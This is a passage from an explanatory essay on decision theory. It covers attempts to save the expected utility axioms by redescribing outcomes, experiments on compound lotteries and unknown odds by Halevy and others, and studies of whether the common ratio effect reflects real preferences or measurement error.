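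Diecidue and colleagues speculate that von Neumann and Morgenstern had a violation of dominance in mind when they wrote of a contradiction. An agent can keep dominance by giving up transitivity, but few defenders of rational choice would welcome that. They conclude that the model describes a psychologically plausible agent but not a rational one, except when every gamble requires the agent to sign a contract. The nuisance of signing is then a good reason to value a prize less when it comes from a gamble, but it also makes a million dollars with paperwork a different prize from a million dollars without it.

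### Describing the prize more fully

The standard defence applies this idea to every case. Let a* be the prize "the daughter gets the treat after a fair toss", and let b* be the same for the son. The parent's toss is then [0.5: a*, 0.5: b*] rather than [0.5: a, 0.5: b]. If a* ~ b*, the axioms imply that the toss is as good as a*. She prefers a* to a, so she can prefer the toss to a without breaking any axiom. She has no reason to toss again, because after the first toss she already has a* or b*.

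Poole and Mackworth take the same step in *Preferences and Utility*, and it removes the violations by people who enjoy gambling. When the roulette player breaks even, she gets "no loss, and a spin of the wheel", which is worth 1 to her instead of 0. Her choice no longer violates dominance, since she prefers this prize to going home without playing.

Allais's problem is harder to resolve this way. Suppose that winning nothing in Gamble 2 is worse than winning nothing in Gamble 4, because the person could have had 100 million for certain. Let 500 million have utility 1, 100 million have utility 0.85, and an ordinary failure to win have utility 0. She prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, since 0.10 is more than 0.11 × 0.85. For her to prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 as well, the disappointing nothing must have a utility below −0.65. Her disappointment must therefore lower the utility of winning nothing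 by more than 65% of the difference between an ordinary failure to win and winning 500 million. Some people may feel it that strongly, but redescribing the outcome commits her to this figure.

Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, notes that philosophers often defend expected utility this way and that hardly anyone else does. He thinks the disagreement is largely verbal. Economists want a utility function for material goods from which they can derive laws of supply and demand, and a parent's wish to be fair really is an exception to such a theory. Philosophers want a general account of how to pursue any goals, so their utility function covers everything the agent ultimately cares about. This explains why the two groups talk past each other, but leaves open how much the axioms still require once the prizes include everything that matters.

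### How redescription can empty the axioms

If prizes can be redescribed without limit, the axioms require almost nothing. Suppose we can represent a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries with numbers, where V(L) is the number for lottery L. We can label every prize with the lottery it comes from, so that an apple from L and an apple from M are different prizes. We can then give every prize from L the utility V(L), which makes the expected utility of L equal to V(L). Both squaring agents maximise expected utility under this description. Substitutability can't rule anything out, because replacing one prize creates a different lottery and so changes the labels on all the others.

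Redescribing prizes can also make transitivity impossible to violate. The philosopher John Broome describes someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home because it would be cowardly to refuse the mountains. If "home, having refused the mountains" and "home, having refused Rome" are different prizes, his preferences don't form a cycle. But Gustafsson's professor could also say that contract A instead of B is a different prize from contract A instead of C, and then the $60 she paid the dean would no longer show that anything was wrong. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* credits Broome with pointing out that redescription can make the requirements of rationality vacuous in this way.

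Models of gambling face a similar risk. Diecidue and colleagues show that if the disutility of gambling can depend in any way on both the sure prize and the gamble, the model can reproduce any preferences, including cyclic ones. They therefore let the disutility depend only on the sure prize.

Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine how the defence performs in three major cases. Schwarz reports that they oppose every kind of redescription, partly because they find it unsystematic. He replies that any theory has to say what an outcome is, and he sees no special reason to think a list of material goods is the right answer. He accepts that his version of expected utility fits any behaviour. We can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave in exactly that way, and he thinks a general theory of goals should allow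 for such an agent.

This is a consistent position, but it gives up much of what defenders of the axioms wanted. If every pattern of choice fits the axioms, they can't show that an agent is irrational until we know what it cares about. A money pump, for example, works only if the agent ends up with what it regards as the same prize it started with, but less money.

### Broome's restriction

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome proposed that we may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In Gustafsson's version, two outcomes count as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain.

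The restriction handles the easy cases well. It is rational to care whether a parent treated her children fairly, so a and a* are different prizes. It isn't rational to care whether an apple came from ticket 17 or ticket 18 if nothing else depends on the number, so those apples are the same prize. The pleasure of gambling is a less clear case. A person can rationally enjoy something that is bad for her, so the economist Alfred Marshall's complaint in 1890 that such pleasures tend to produce "a restless, feverish character" doesn't show that enjoying them is irrational.

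The drawback is that we can no longer apply the axioms without first judging which preferences are rational. Mamou, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, explains that Broome used this to argue against a moderate form of Humeanism, the view that reason requires our preferences to be consistent but doesn't otherwise limit what we prefer. Broome argued that requiring consistency rules nothing out unless reason also requires indifference between some outcomes. Anyone who wants transitivity to exclude anything must therefore accept some rational limits on preferences.

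Schwarz rejects the restriction. Suppose rationality requires indifference between x and y, but someone prefers x anyway and pays to get it. Under the restriction, her utilities for x and y have to be equal, so she counts as violating expected utility theory. Schwarz thinks that her desire is irrational, but that she chooses exactly as she should given that desire.

A bigger difficulty arises when people disagree about whether a preference is rational. Buchak thinks an agent may reasonably care about the worst result that a gamble could have had. If she is right, Broome's criterion seems to let us include that result in the description of each prize, and the agent then satisfies the axioms; otherwise the agent violates them. We therefore have to decide whether the concern is rational before we can use the axioms, so they can't settle the dispute. Buchak opposes such redescriptions, but according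 to Schwarz, Richard Pettigrew has shown how to restate her theory as ordinary expected utility with a restricted utility function.

### Gambles that cannot exist

Even a restrained redescription rules out some of the lotteries that the von Neumann–Morgenstern proof requires. The proof assumes preferences over every lottery on the list of prizes, including one that gives a* for certain. But nobody can offer the parent a* for certain, because if her daughter is certain to get the treat, there was no fair toss. Nor can anyone offer her a 90% chance of a* and a 10% chance of b*, because a fair toss makes a* and b* equally likely, so every possible lottery over these prizes must give them equal probability.

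The shorter descriptions fail as well. If a now means that the daughter gets the treat without a fair toss, then the lottery [0.5: a, 0.5: b] is a fair toss that gives out the treat without a fair toss. The parent can never face this lottery, but substitutability would still require it to be as good as a.

These gaps affect what we can learn from her choices. In any possible lottery, a* and b* each have the same probability q, so together they add

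q × (u(a*) + u(b*))

to its expected utility. Her choices can reveal the sum of the two utilities but not how it divides between them. If the sum is 2, utilities of 1 and 1 fit her choices exactly as well as 1.5 and 0.5. The theorem usually determines a utility for every prize, up to scale and zero point, and here it can't.

One response is to ask which of the impossible gambles she prefers anyway. She can say whether it would be better to learn that her daughter won a fair toss or that her son did, although nobody could offer her that choice. This makes sense if outcomes are complete histories of the world, which Schwarz mentions as a natural view in ethics. But the utilities then rest on comparisons that no choice could confirm, so an economist who infers preferences from behaviour can't use them.

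Another is to use a theory that doesn't need arbitrary gambles. In Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the agent ranks propositions, such as "my daughter gets the treat after a fair toss". The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each is, given that the proposition is true. The parent can rank the toss and each of its results without considering a 90% chance of winning a fair toss. But her preferences generally determine her utilities less precisely than in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (Mongin and Baccelli 2020) discusses a book by Richard Bradley that reorganises decision theory around this approach and largely endorses redescription as a reply to Allais and Ellsberg.

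We could also restrict the axioms to gambles that can exist. Diecidue and colleagues' model of gambling already does this, although they don't present it as a redescription. If we read u(x) as the utility of "x, won in a gamble" and v(x) as the utility of "x, for certain", their agent maximises expected utility over the longer list of prizes. They never need to offer "x, won in a gamble" for certain, because they measure u only by comparing risky lotteries with each other. Some preferences still violate the model, since independence has to hold among all risky lotteries.

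A similar treatment of fairness would work for a parent who cares only whether a toss was exactly fair. It would help little with the parent who multiplies the two chances, because she values a 60–40 draw almost as much as a fair toss. She needs a separate label for each probability, and we can then find utilities to fit any ranking of draws between the two children.

### What the parent thinks after the toss

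We can test whether a redescription is accurate by asking what the agent values once the chance event is over. Suppose the daughter has the treat, and we ask the parent to compare this with the daughter getting it without a toss. If the parent thinks the actual result is better because she didn't pass over her son, then a* and a are different prizes to her, and the longer description is accurate. But she may think the two results are equally good and still insist that she was right to prefer the toss beforehand. In that case she values the lottery itself rather than anything in its results, and using the longer description would hide a real violation of substitutability.

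Two people can give the usual answers to Allais's problem for different reasons. One would be miserable if she gave up a certain fortune and won nothing, so that outcome is worse for her than just winning no money. The other would feel no worse than after any other loss, but she values having a guarantee. Only the first can redescribe the outcomes without misreporting what she cares about.

The second person has to reply that she may want a guarantee, or a fair chance, for its own sake. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that the dynamic arguments against such people depend on this point. If attitudes to uncertain prospects help define an agent's ends, we can't show that a series of choices is irrational just by pointing to the outcomes. Critics would have to argue that a fair chance isn't worth wanting apart from its results, and neither substitutability nor decomposability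 gives them a reason to think so.

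## Whether people who treat compound lotteries differently are mistaken

In experiments, most people value a two-stage lottery differently from a one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. Some of them may care about the stages, as Segal's agents do. Others may have multiplied the probabilities wrongly or not at all. Decomposability applies to people who know the final probabilities, so arithmetic mistakes are weak evidence about whether the axiom is a good rule. But a preference and a mistake can lead to the same choices, so economists have had to separate them indirectly. Many started by asking whether people who treat compound lotteries differently also avoid unknown odds.

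### Halevy's four urns

Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, asked people at the University of British Columbia to bet on the colour of a ball from each of four urns. Every urn held ten balls, each of them red or black:

- **Half and half:** five red balls and five black.
- **Unknown:** red and black in unknown proportions.
- **Eleven tickets:** someone draws one of eleven tickets, numbered 0 to 10, and the number on it is the number of red balls.
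- **All or nothing:** the same, but with only two tickets, 0 and 10, so all the balls have the same colour.

People chose their colours before anyone drew the tickets. Either colour has a final probability of one half in every urn except the unknown one.

Halevy measured what each bet was worth to people by asking for the lowest price at which they would sell it. A computer then generated a random offer for each bet. If the offer was above the stated price, the person sold the bet for the offered amount, and otherwise she played it. An expected utility maximiser does best by naming the bet's true worth to her, because a higher price could make her miss a good offer and a lower one could make her sell for too little. In the first round, 104 people played for 2 Canadian dollars per urn. In a second round, 38 people played for $20 per urn after more practice with the pricing.

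| Urn | Average price, $2 prize | Average price, $20 prize |
|---|---|---|
| Half and half | $1.06 | $8.37 |
| Unknown | $0.88 | $6.66 |
| Eleven tickets | $0.93 | $7.25 |
| All or nothing | $0.95 | $7.74 |

The half-and-half urn had the highest average price in both rounds. People saw it first in the $2 round, but Halevy varied the order in the $20 round and the result held.

Only 23 of the 142 people set the same price for all three urns with known odds, and 22 of those 23 also set that price for the unknown urn. Of the other 119, 113 priced the unknown urn differently from the half-and-half urn. If the two habits were unrelated, we would expect only four or five people, rather than 22, to price all four urns alike. Halevy concludes that failure to reduce compound lotteries underlies Ellsberg's problem.

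This link doesn't show that people dislike stages. Someone who can't work out the odds for the eleven-ticket urn might treat them as unknown, and she would then value both urns less for the same reason. Halevy also found that people who had taken an advanced mathematics course were more likely to price every bet at exactly its average payout. In the $2 round, 21% of them did so, compared with 10% of the others. In the $20 round, the shares were 40% and 6%. This suggests that calculation matters, although people who choose such courses may differ in other ways, and only four people in the $20 round priced every bet at its average payout.

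### Two patterns in the prices

The theories from the section on stages make different predictions about the urns with known odds. The table applies two of the earlier rules and shows the one-stage chance of winning that would be exactly as good as each bet:

| Urn | Agent that reduces | Squaring agent that folds back | Smooth formula with square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half and half | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
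| Eleven tickets | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| All or nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

For example, the square roots of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 average about 0.646, and squaring this gives 0.42. Klibanoff and colleagues intended their formula for unknown odds, and an agent that used it only for those odds would value these three urns equally. Halevy also considers agents that apply it to known odds.

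Halevy sorted people by their prices for these three urns. For 58 people, the smooth formula fitted best, with prices rising or falling steadily from the half-and-half urn to the eleven-ticket urn to the all-or-nothing urn. For another 58, Segal's theory fitted best, with similar prices for the half-and-half and all-or-nothing urns and a more distant price for the eleven-ticket urn. The answers of 47 of these people matched neither theory exactly, so Halevy had to allow for errors in pricing to classify them.

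A regular pattern of choices can still be a mistake. Halevy describes an explanation he proposed with Vincent Feltkamp, in which people carry over a rule from situations where an urn pays more than once. Suppose we draw two balls from the same urn, replacing the first before drawing the second, and pay for each ball of the chosen colour. The average payment is the same for all three urns, but the chance of winning nothing is 25% for half and half, 35% for eleven tickets and 50% for all or nothing. A cautious person therefore has a good reason to prefer half and half. If she keeps this preference when we draw only one ball, she is using a sensible rule where the reason for it no longer applies, not showing a taste for fewer stages or a problem with multiplication.

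### Better-trained subjects

Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido repeated the comparison in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity* (2015), with 115 students in France and a prize of €50. Seventy-five were advanced engineering students at an elite school, and 40 came from other fields. The students chose between each bet and a series of sure amounts, which gave the bet's certainty equivalent to the nearest euro.

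| | Halevy | Abdellaoui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People who reduced compound lotteries | 23 of 142 | 17 of 115 |
| Of those who reduced, indifferent to unknown odds | 22 of 23 | 13 of 17 |
| Of those indifferent to unknown odds, also reduced | 22 of 28 | 13 of 30 |

Abdellaoui and colleagues also found a link between reducing compound lotteries and being indifferent to unknown odds, but it was weaker in both directions than Halevy's. All four people who reduced compound lotteries and still minded unknown odds were engineers, which is too few people for a firm conclusion about engineers. The numbers in the last row of the table are larger, and more than half of those who were indifferent to unknown odds valued the compound lotteries differently from the simple one. Abdellaoui and colleagues used three compound lotteries where Halevy had two, which made their test of reduction stricter,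 but they reached similar conclusions when they left out the extra one.

Training made no difference to how many people passed this test, since about 15% of each group did. It made more difference to the size of the gap between simple and compound lotteries. In a separate experiment with 94 students, Abdellaoui and colleagues varied the final chance of winning. On average, students valued compound lotteries below simple ones by these amounts:

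| Final chance of winning | Engineers | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | €0.34 | €0.39 |
| 1/2 | €0.14 | €2.36 |
| 11/12 | €1.11 | €3.46 |

The gaps were smaller among engineers, as we would expect if much of the gap came from difficulty with the odds. The school selects its students for academic ability, so the engineers' courses may not be the reason their gaps were smaller.

The gap also depended on the type of compound lottery. It averaged €0.66, too small to distinguish from zero, when the first draw selected an urn with balls of a single colour and so settled the result. It averaged about €1.87 when the first draw moved two balls from a larger urn to a smaller one and the second draw picked one of those two.

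The arithmetic is harder in the second type. Suppose eleven of twelve balls in the larger urn win. The chance that both balls drawn from it win is 11/12 × 10/11 = 10/12, and the chance that exactly one does is 2/12. The final chance of winning is therefore 10/12 + 2/12 × 1/2 = 11/12. Each of the twelve balls is equally likely to be the last one drawn, which gives the same answer more quickly, but a student might not notice this. Mistakes could explain the larger gap for the harder lottery. So could the preferences of Segal's time-neutral agent, who doesn't mind a second stage without any chance in it. The compound lotteries that are easiest to calculate are often the ones this agent treats as simple.

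The effect of task order is harder to explain as a matter of taste. Among students who saw the compound lotteries first, the gap grew clearly with the chance of winning, from −€0.78 to €3.81. Among those who saw the simple lotteries first, it showed no clear trend. A settled dislike of stages would probably not depend on which lotteries people had just seen.

### Errors in the answers

Dean and Ortoleva (2019) also found that aversion to compound lotteries was strongly correlated with aversion to unknown odds. Their paper, *The empirical relationship between nonstandard economic behaviors*, measured 11 behaviours in 190 people. An earlier version, *Is it All Connected?* (2015), lists the other behaviours, which include impatience, loss aversion and two patterns from Allais-type problems.

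Chew, Miao and Zhong (2023), in *Ellsberg meets Keynes at an urn*, found that both attitudes are also related to how people treat "almost-objective" uncertainty. An example is a bet on whether a distant decimal digit of tomorrow's temperature is odd, where almost any reasonable beliefs about the weather make the chance close to one half. The bet has no stages whose probabilities need multiplying, so multiplication errors alone can't easily explain this connection. But the bettor still has to work out why the chance is close to one half, which some people may also find difficult.

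All these correlations depend on how accurately people's answers reflect their attitudes. *Experimenting with Measurement Error* (Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv, 2019) develops methods for correcting such measurement error and applies them to repeated surveys of Caltech students. In replications of three classic experiments, allowing for this error changed the results substantially.

Independent measurement errors make a correlation look weaker than it is. Suppose aversion to compound lotteries and aversion to unknown odds were the same trait, but only 60% of the variation in each measure came from real differences between people. The observed correlation would be 0.6 instead of 1. A researcher can ask similar questions twice to estimate how much of the variation is error, then correct for it.

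Shared errors have the opposite effect. Halevy's design measures aversion to compound lotteries and aversion to unknown odds against the same benchmark, the price a person gives for the half-and-half bet. If someone who values all the bets at $1 prices that one at $1.10 by mistake, she appears to have both aversions. If everyone valued all the bets equally and made independent errors of the same typical size in pricing each one, the two measures would have a correlation of 0.5, even though nobody had either aversion.

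Halevy recognised this problem and also compared two differences that have no price in common. One is the price of the unknown urn minus the price of half and half, and the other is the price of all or nothing minus the price of eleven tickets. Across all participants, the two differences were weakly correlated in both rounds, at −0.10 and −0.21. Among those who fitted the smooth formula, the correlation was 0.45 with the $2 prize and 0.59 with the $20 prize. Among those who fitted Segal's theory, it was −0.62 and −0.77. Each theory predicts the sign that Halevy found in its group.

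However, the benchmark price affects the correlations again when we sort people, because it helps determine their group. Suppose again that prices differ from a person's true value only by independent, normally distributed errors. Among people whose price for eleven tickets falls in the middle, the correlation would be about 0.5. Among the rest, it would be about −0.2, or −0.33 if we kept only those who priced half and half the same as all or nothing. The correlations in the smooth group are therefore about as strong as errors alone would produce, while those in Segal's group are much stronger.

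Random errors can't explain everything else in the data either. They wouldn't lower the average price of the compound bets, since people would price them too high as often as too low. But the strict test of reduction, which requires identical prices, makes violations look more common than they are. In the $2 round, people set prices by moving a lever, so someone who valued two bets equally could fail the test by a cent. Careless people would usually fail both this test and the one for unknown odds, while careful people could pass both, which would create some of the link between the two results. Halevy removed the people who had priced every bet at its average payout and still found a link, though only five of the 22 who had passed both tests remained.

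### Paying for one task at random

In many experiments, including those of Abdellaoui and colleagues, people answer several questions but are paid for only one, chosen at random. This keeps winnings on one question from affecting the next. It also turns the session into a compound lottery, with the random choice of question as its first stage.

To see why this matters, consider someone who follows a rank-dependent rule with r(p) = √p and values money at its face value. She values a 25% chance of $100 at √0.25 × 100 = $50. She also reduces compound lotteries, so she gives the same value to a bet that pays $100 if two coin tosses both land heads. The experimenter gives her two tasks:

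- Choose between a sure $52 and a 25% chance of $100.
- Choose between a sure $52 and $100 if two coin tosses both land heads.

A further toss decides which task the experimenter will pay for.

If she treats each task separately, she takes $52 both times, and the experimenter correctly concludes that she values the two bets alike. But she may reduce the whole session to its final probabilities. Taking $52 in one task and the bet in the other gives her a 50% chance of $52, a 12.5% chance of $100, and nothing otherwise. She values this at √0.625 × 52 + √0.125 × 48, or about $58.

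| Her answers | Worth of the session if she reduces it |
|---|---|
| $52 in both tasks | $52 |
| $52 in one task, the bet in the other | $58 |
| The bet in both tasks | $50 |

She therefore accepts one bet and refuses another with the same final probabilities. The experimenter would count this as violating decomposability, although she has applied the axiom to everything, including the session. A group of people like her wouldn't necessarily dislike two-stage lotteries on average, because she doesn't care which of the two bets she accepts.

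This can't happen if she satisfies independence. Each task then adds half the expected utility of her answer to the value of the session, so her best answer in one task doesn't depend on the other. It also can't happen if she folds back, since she then decides each task by comparing certainty equivalents. But an agent that folds back and violates independence doesn't reduce the session to its final probabilities. Experimenters who use random payment to study such agents therefore rely on a failure of decomposability, or on people not thinking about the session as a whole.

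Halevy traces this objection to a 1986 paper by the economist Charles Holt, and avoids it by paying for all four bets. A small drawback is that people then hold several bets at once and may care about their total winnings. The random offers raise a further problem, because they turn even a single pricing question into a lottery. Halevy reports a 1987 result by Karni and Safra that the prices obtained this way rank lotteries correctly only if people satisfy independence. They also showed that every other method of rewarding people for stating certainty equivalents truthfully requires the axiom too. Halevy replies that someone who reduces compound lotteries sees the three bets with known odds as the same lottery, so she should price them equally even if the price isn't their true worth to her.

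In *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities*, Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012) tested whether the method of payment affects the results. Some people made a single choice and were paid for it, while others made many choices and were paid for one picked at random. They found no violations of reduction among people who made only one choice. Abdellaoui and colleagues describe the Harrison group's evidence on reduction as mixed and cite the group for finding some distortion from random payment. They also cite earlier experiments by Chris Starmer, Robert Sugden and others in which people mostly treated each task separately.

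The result for single choices rules out the session as a cause. But when each person makes only one choice, researchers can't check whether the same person would treat two lotteries alike. They have to compare groups, and opposite violations can cancel out. Suppose 50 of 100 people choose a simple lottery over a sure sum, and 50 of another 100 choose the compound version. This could mean that nobody cares about the stages, or that 20 people in each group like them enough to change their choice and another 20 dislike them enough to do so. In Halevy's $2 round, some people priced the eleven-ticket urn above the half-and-half urn, in one case by $1.02. So the absence of an average effect is good evidence against a widespread dislike of stages, but weaker evidence that individuals obey the axiom.

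### Tests that separate taste from error

A taste and an error should respond differently when we change how people meet a lottery:

| Change | If people dislike the stages | If people misjudge the odds |
|---|---|---|
| State the final probability next to the lottery | The gap remains | The gap shrinks |
| Use easier numbers but keep the stages | The gap remains | The gap shrinks |
| Teach people to multiply probabilities | The gap remains | The gap shrinks |
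| Keep the calculation but remove the chance | The gap disappears | The gap remains |

Evidence from lotteries with easier numbers suggests that people who treat compound lotteries differently are making a mistake. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) reports an experiment with students and policy makers, most of whom reduced compound lotteries with known odds when the probabilities were simple enough. Their attitudes to unknown odds were also much more closely related to their attitudes to compound lotteries with one subjective layer of uncertainty than to their attitudes to those with fully known odds.

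In *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti varied both the complexity of the bets and the sophistication of the people who took them. More sophisticated people still avoided unknown odds, but the strong link between this aversion and treating compound lotteries differently did not hold at every level of sophistication. Among less sophisticated people, attitudes to complexity explained part of the aversion to unknown odds. This suggests the link in Halevy's data comes partly from people who find both kinds of bet hard to evaluate.

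Similarly, according to Abdellaoui and colleagues, Halevy found in 2012 that between 20% and 30% of people were still not indifferent to unknown odds after being taught to reduce compound lotteries. Inability to multiply is not a good explanation of their attitude to unknown odds. Klibanoff and colleagues' theory fits these people's choices better than Segal's because it allows a separate attitude to unknown odds.

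An experimenter can remove the chance from a lottery by keeping its description but paying its average value for certain. For Halevy's eleven-ticket urn with a $20 prize, the payment would be $20 multiplied by the average share of red balls over all eleven tickets, which is exactly $10. Someone who prices it at $8 has misjudged a sure payment, and no attitude to stages could justify that price. When experimenters tried this with simple lotteries, people misvalued the sure payments in much the same pattern as the lotteries, and to about the same degree. People who made larger errors with the sure payments also tended to show the pattern more strongly in the lotteries. Compound lotteries require at least as much calculation, so similar errors probably explain part of the difference in how people treat them.

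A related test uses unknown odds. Suppose an urn contains balls of two colours, red and black, in unknown proportions. We draw a ball, put it back, draw again, and pay a prize if the colours match. If p is the share of red balls, the chance of winning is p² + (1−p)², which is at least one half. With seven red balls out of ten, it is 0.58. Someone who prefers a known 45% chance of the same prize is choosing a lower chance of winning than any composition of the urn would give her. Even an agent that always assumes the worst composition would choose the urn, so caution about unknown odds can't explain her choice.

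People may also discount a lottery because they know they could misjudge it. A shopper who can't tell whether a complicated phone contract is good value may reasonably prefer a simple one, even if she has made no error and doesn't dislike the contract's structure. Someone who doubts her own calculation might likewise offer less for a compound lottery. If she were told the final probability, she would have no reason for caution, so she doesn't reject decomposability when the odds are known. But it would be unfair to call her mistaken, since she may have allowed correctly for the risk of miscalculating.

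These experiments are a poor test of the strongest reasons for caring about stages. The people in Halevy's study learned their results within a single session, so early news couldn't help them plan and they had little time to hope while they waited. Even if misjudged odds explain the whole gap in their prices, a student could still be right to prefer getting her exam grade in one letter to getting separate marks over a week.

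## Whether failures of substitutability are stable and survive reflection

Choices that violate substitutability may be mistakes too. Someone who gives the usual answers to Allais's problem may value a guarantee, as Allais thought, or she may have chosen carelessly and would answer differently tomorrow. Or she may give the same answers every time until she sees which axiom they violate, and then change her mind, as Savage did. Economists have studied these possibilities mostly with a simpler pair of choices, which Allais also devised.

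### The common ratio test

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave this test its best-known form in 1979:

| | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 3,000 for certain | 0.8 chance of 4,000 |
| Second choice | 0.25 chance of 3,000 | 0.2 chance of 4,000 |

The second choice divides both chances of winning by four, so their ratio stays the same. Under expected utility, a person who takes the safe option in the first choice should also take it in the second. The common ratio effect is the tendency to take the safe option in the first choice and the risky option in the second.

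Kahneman and Tversky reported that 80% of 95 people took the sure 3,000 in the first choice and 65% took the 0.2 chance of 4,000 in the second, so at least 45% must have given both answers. Chambers and Echenique (2026), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, quote 82% and 83% for these gambles, but those figures come from a different pair of problems in the 1979 paper, with prizes of 2,400 and 2,500. The error makes the effect look stronger than it was, because 82% and 83% would mean that at least 65% gave both answers.

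### How often the effect appears

Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, collected 143 versions of the test from 39 articles, with 14,909 pairs of answers. The effect appeared in 85 versions (59.4%). There was no clear effect in 43 versions, and the effect was reversed in the other 15, with more people taking the risky option first and the safe option second. In their earlier review of Allais's original problem, the usual pattern appeared in 46.9% of 81 versions and the reverse in 19.8%.

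The result depends heavily on the numbers the experimenter chooses. The share of people who show the pattern is about 13 percentage points higher when the experimenter divides the chances by 100, as Allais did, instead of by four. The pattern is also more common when the smaller prize is close to the larger one.

Large imaginary prizes make the pattern more common, while large real prizes seem to make it less common. The finding about real prizes is no longer statistically significant once Blavatskyy and colleagues allow for similarities between experiments in the same country. They suggest that the evidence against expected utility would look different if researchers had usually picked other numbers.

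### Whether random error could produce it

An agent that obeys all the axioms but sometimes makes errors can show the common ratio effect. Suppose winning nothing has utility 0, 3,000 has utility 0.85 and 4,000 has utility 1. The agent prefers the safe option by 0.05 in the first choice. In the second, the safe option is worth 0.2125 and the risky one 0.2, so the difference is only 0.0125. If a random error with a typical size of 0.05 disturbs each comparison, the agent takes the safe option 84% of the time in the first choice but only 60% of the time in the second. Its pairs of answers are then:

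| First choice | Second choice | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 50% |
| Safe | Risky | 34% |
| Risky | Safe | 10% |
| Risky | Risky | 6% |

The common ratio pattern is more than three times as frequent as its reverse, even though the agent's underlying preferences satisfy both axioms. If 3,000 had a utility of 0.75, the agent would prefer the risky options and the reverse pattern would be more frequent. This fits the finding that the effect depends on how close the two prizes are.

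McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, conclude that we can infer little about people's preferences from existing choices unless we make strong assumptions about error. They instead asked 900 people to name two sums of money. The first, received for certain, had to be exactly as good as a gamble like the 0.8 chance of 4,000. A 0.25 chance of the second had to be exactly as good as a 0.2 chance of 4,000. Under expected utility the two sums are equal, while someone with a real common ratio preference makes the second sum larger. McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic preference of this kind, although individuals differed a great deal.

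In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply that errors can bias the sums as well. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of the money, so the first gamble is worth a sure 2,560. If errors raise or lower its estimate of the gamble's utility by 2, the sums it names average 2,564. In the second question, the agent has only a 0.25 chance of receiving the sum, so the sum's utility must change by four times as much to offset the same error, and the average rises to 2,624. In this example the bias creates a common ratio effect, so it can't explain why McGranaghan and colleagues found none. But Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that, under one set of assumptions McGranaghan and colleagues use, expected utility with errors is consistent with a wide range of stated sums.

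They also question the claim that error explains the choices. In the table above, the error applies to a whole lottery, so at any given moment the agent isn't ranking lotteries by expected utility. If the error instead affects the utility of a prize, it makes the safe option more or less attractive in both choices at once. The agent takes the safe option equally often in each, and any difference in frequency is evidence against expected utility.

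Echenique and Tserenjigmid propose a stricter test that works under both accounts of error. It counts an effect only if the majority choice changes from safe to risky. The agent in the table passes as an expected utility maximiser, because 84% and 60% are both more than half. Kahneman and Tversky's respondents do not, since the share choosing the safe option fell from 80% to 35%. Among the 143 versions that Blavatskyy and colleagues collected, 41% show the effect under this test and 7% show the reverse. (Echenique and Tserenjigmid say the review found the effect in 78% of versions, but the review's figure is 59.4%.) In McGranaghan and colleagues' data, the effect and its reverse each appear 10% of the time.

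The stricter test can still mislead when each person in a group chooses only once. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer the sure sum and take it 95% of the time, while the other 40 prefer the gamble so strongly that they always take the riskier option. About 57 people take the safe option in the first choice. In the second choice, where the differences in utility are a quarter as large, the first group takes the safe option only about 66% of the time, so about 40 of the 100 people choose it. The majority switches from safe to risky even though everyone's preferences fit expected utility.

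### Asking the same person many times

We can avoid this problem by asking each person the same question repeatedly. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues gave 115 students in Zurich 18 pairs of lotteries, each shown 11 times. In one pair, the students chose between 16 Swiss francs for certain and a 0.8 chance of 21 francs. Every student answered at least one repeated question inconsistently, so their choices did contain error.

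To separate preference from error, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used how long each answer took. People usually decide faster when they have a stronger preference. Suppose a student chooses the safe option eight times out of 11. We count only the answers she gave within one second, then those within two seconds, and so on. If she chose the safe option at least as often as the other option within every time limit, she must prefer it under a very broad range of assumptions about utility and error. Otherwise, the method is inconclusive, even though she chose the safe option more often overall.

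The method identified a preference in almost 90% of cases. Among students whose preferences it could identify in both choices, the shares who preferred the risky option were:

| Set of prizes | First choice (safe option is certain) | Second choice (chances scaled down) |
|---|---|---|
| I | 9% | 61% |
| II | 12% | 65% |
| III | 14% | 52% |

Random error can't easily explain differences this large. The results were weaker for gambles like Allais's original ones, with rises from 37% to 52% and from 34% to 53% in two sets and no significant change in a third. The students also knew they would be paid for one randomly chosen answer, which can affect the choices of people who violate independence.

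Alós-Ferrer and colleagues agree that earlier choice data couldn't rule out error. They think McGranaghan and colleagues' test may have missed the effect because it assumes errors are symmetric. Symmetric errors would always satisfy the response-time condition, but the condition failed in about 10% of cases here and in up to 43% in other experiments.

The two groups also used different probabilities and prizes, which may explain much of the disagreement. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026), McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues later measured both kinds of preference across a wide range of probabilities and prizes, and they report regularities that the leading alternatives to expected utility can't explain either. So some people have stable preferences that violate expected utility, but the theories economists built around a few famous gambles may describe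 those preferences badly.

### Splitting the test into steps

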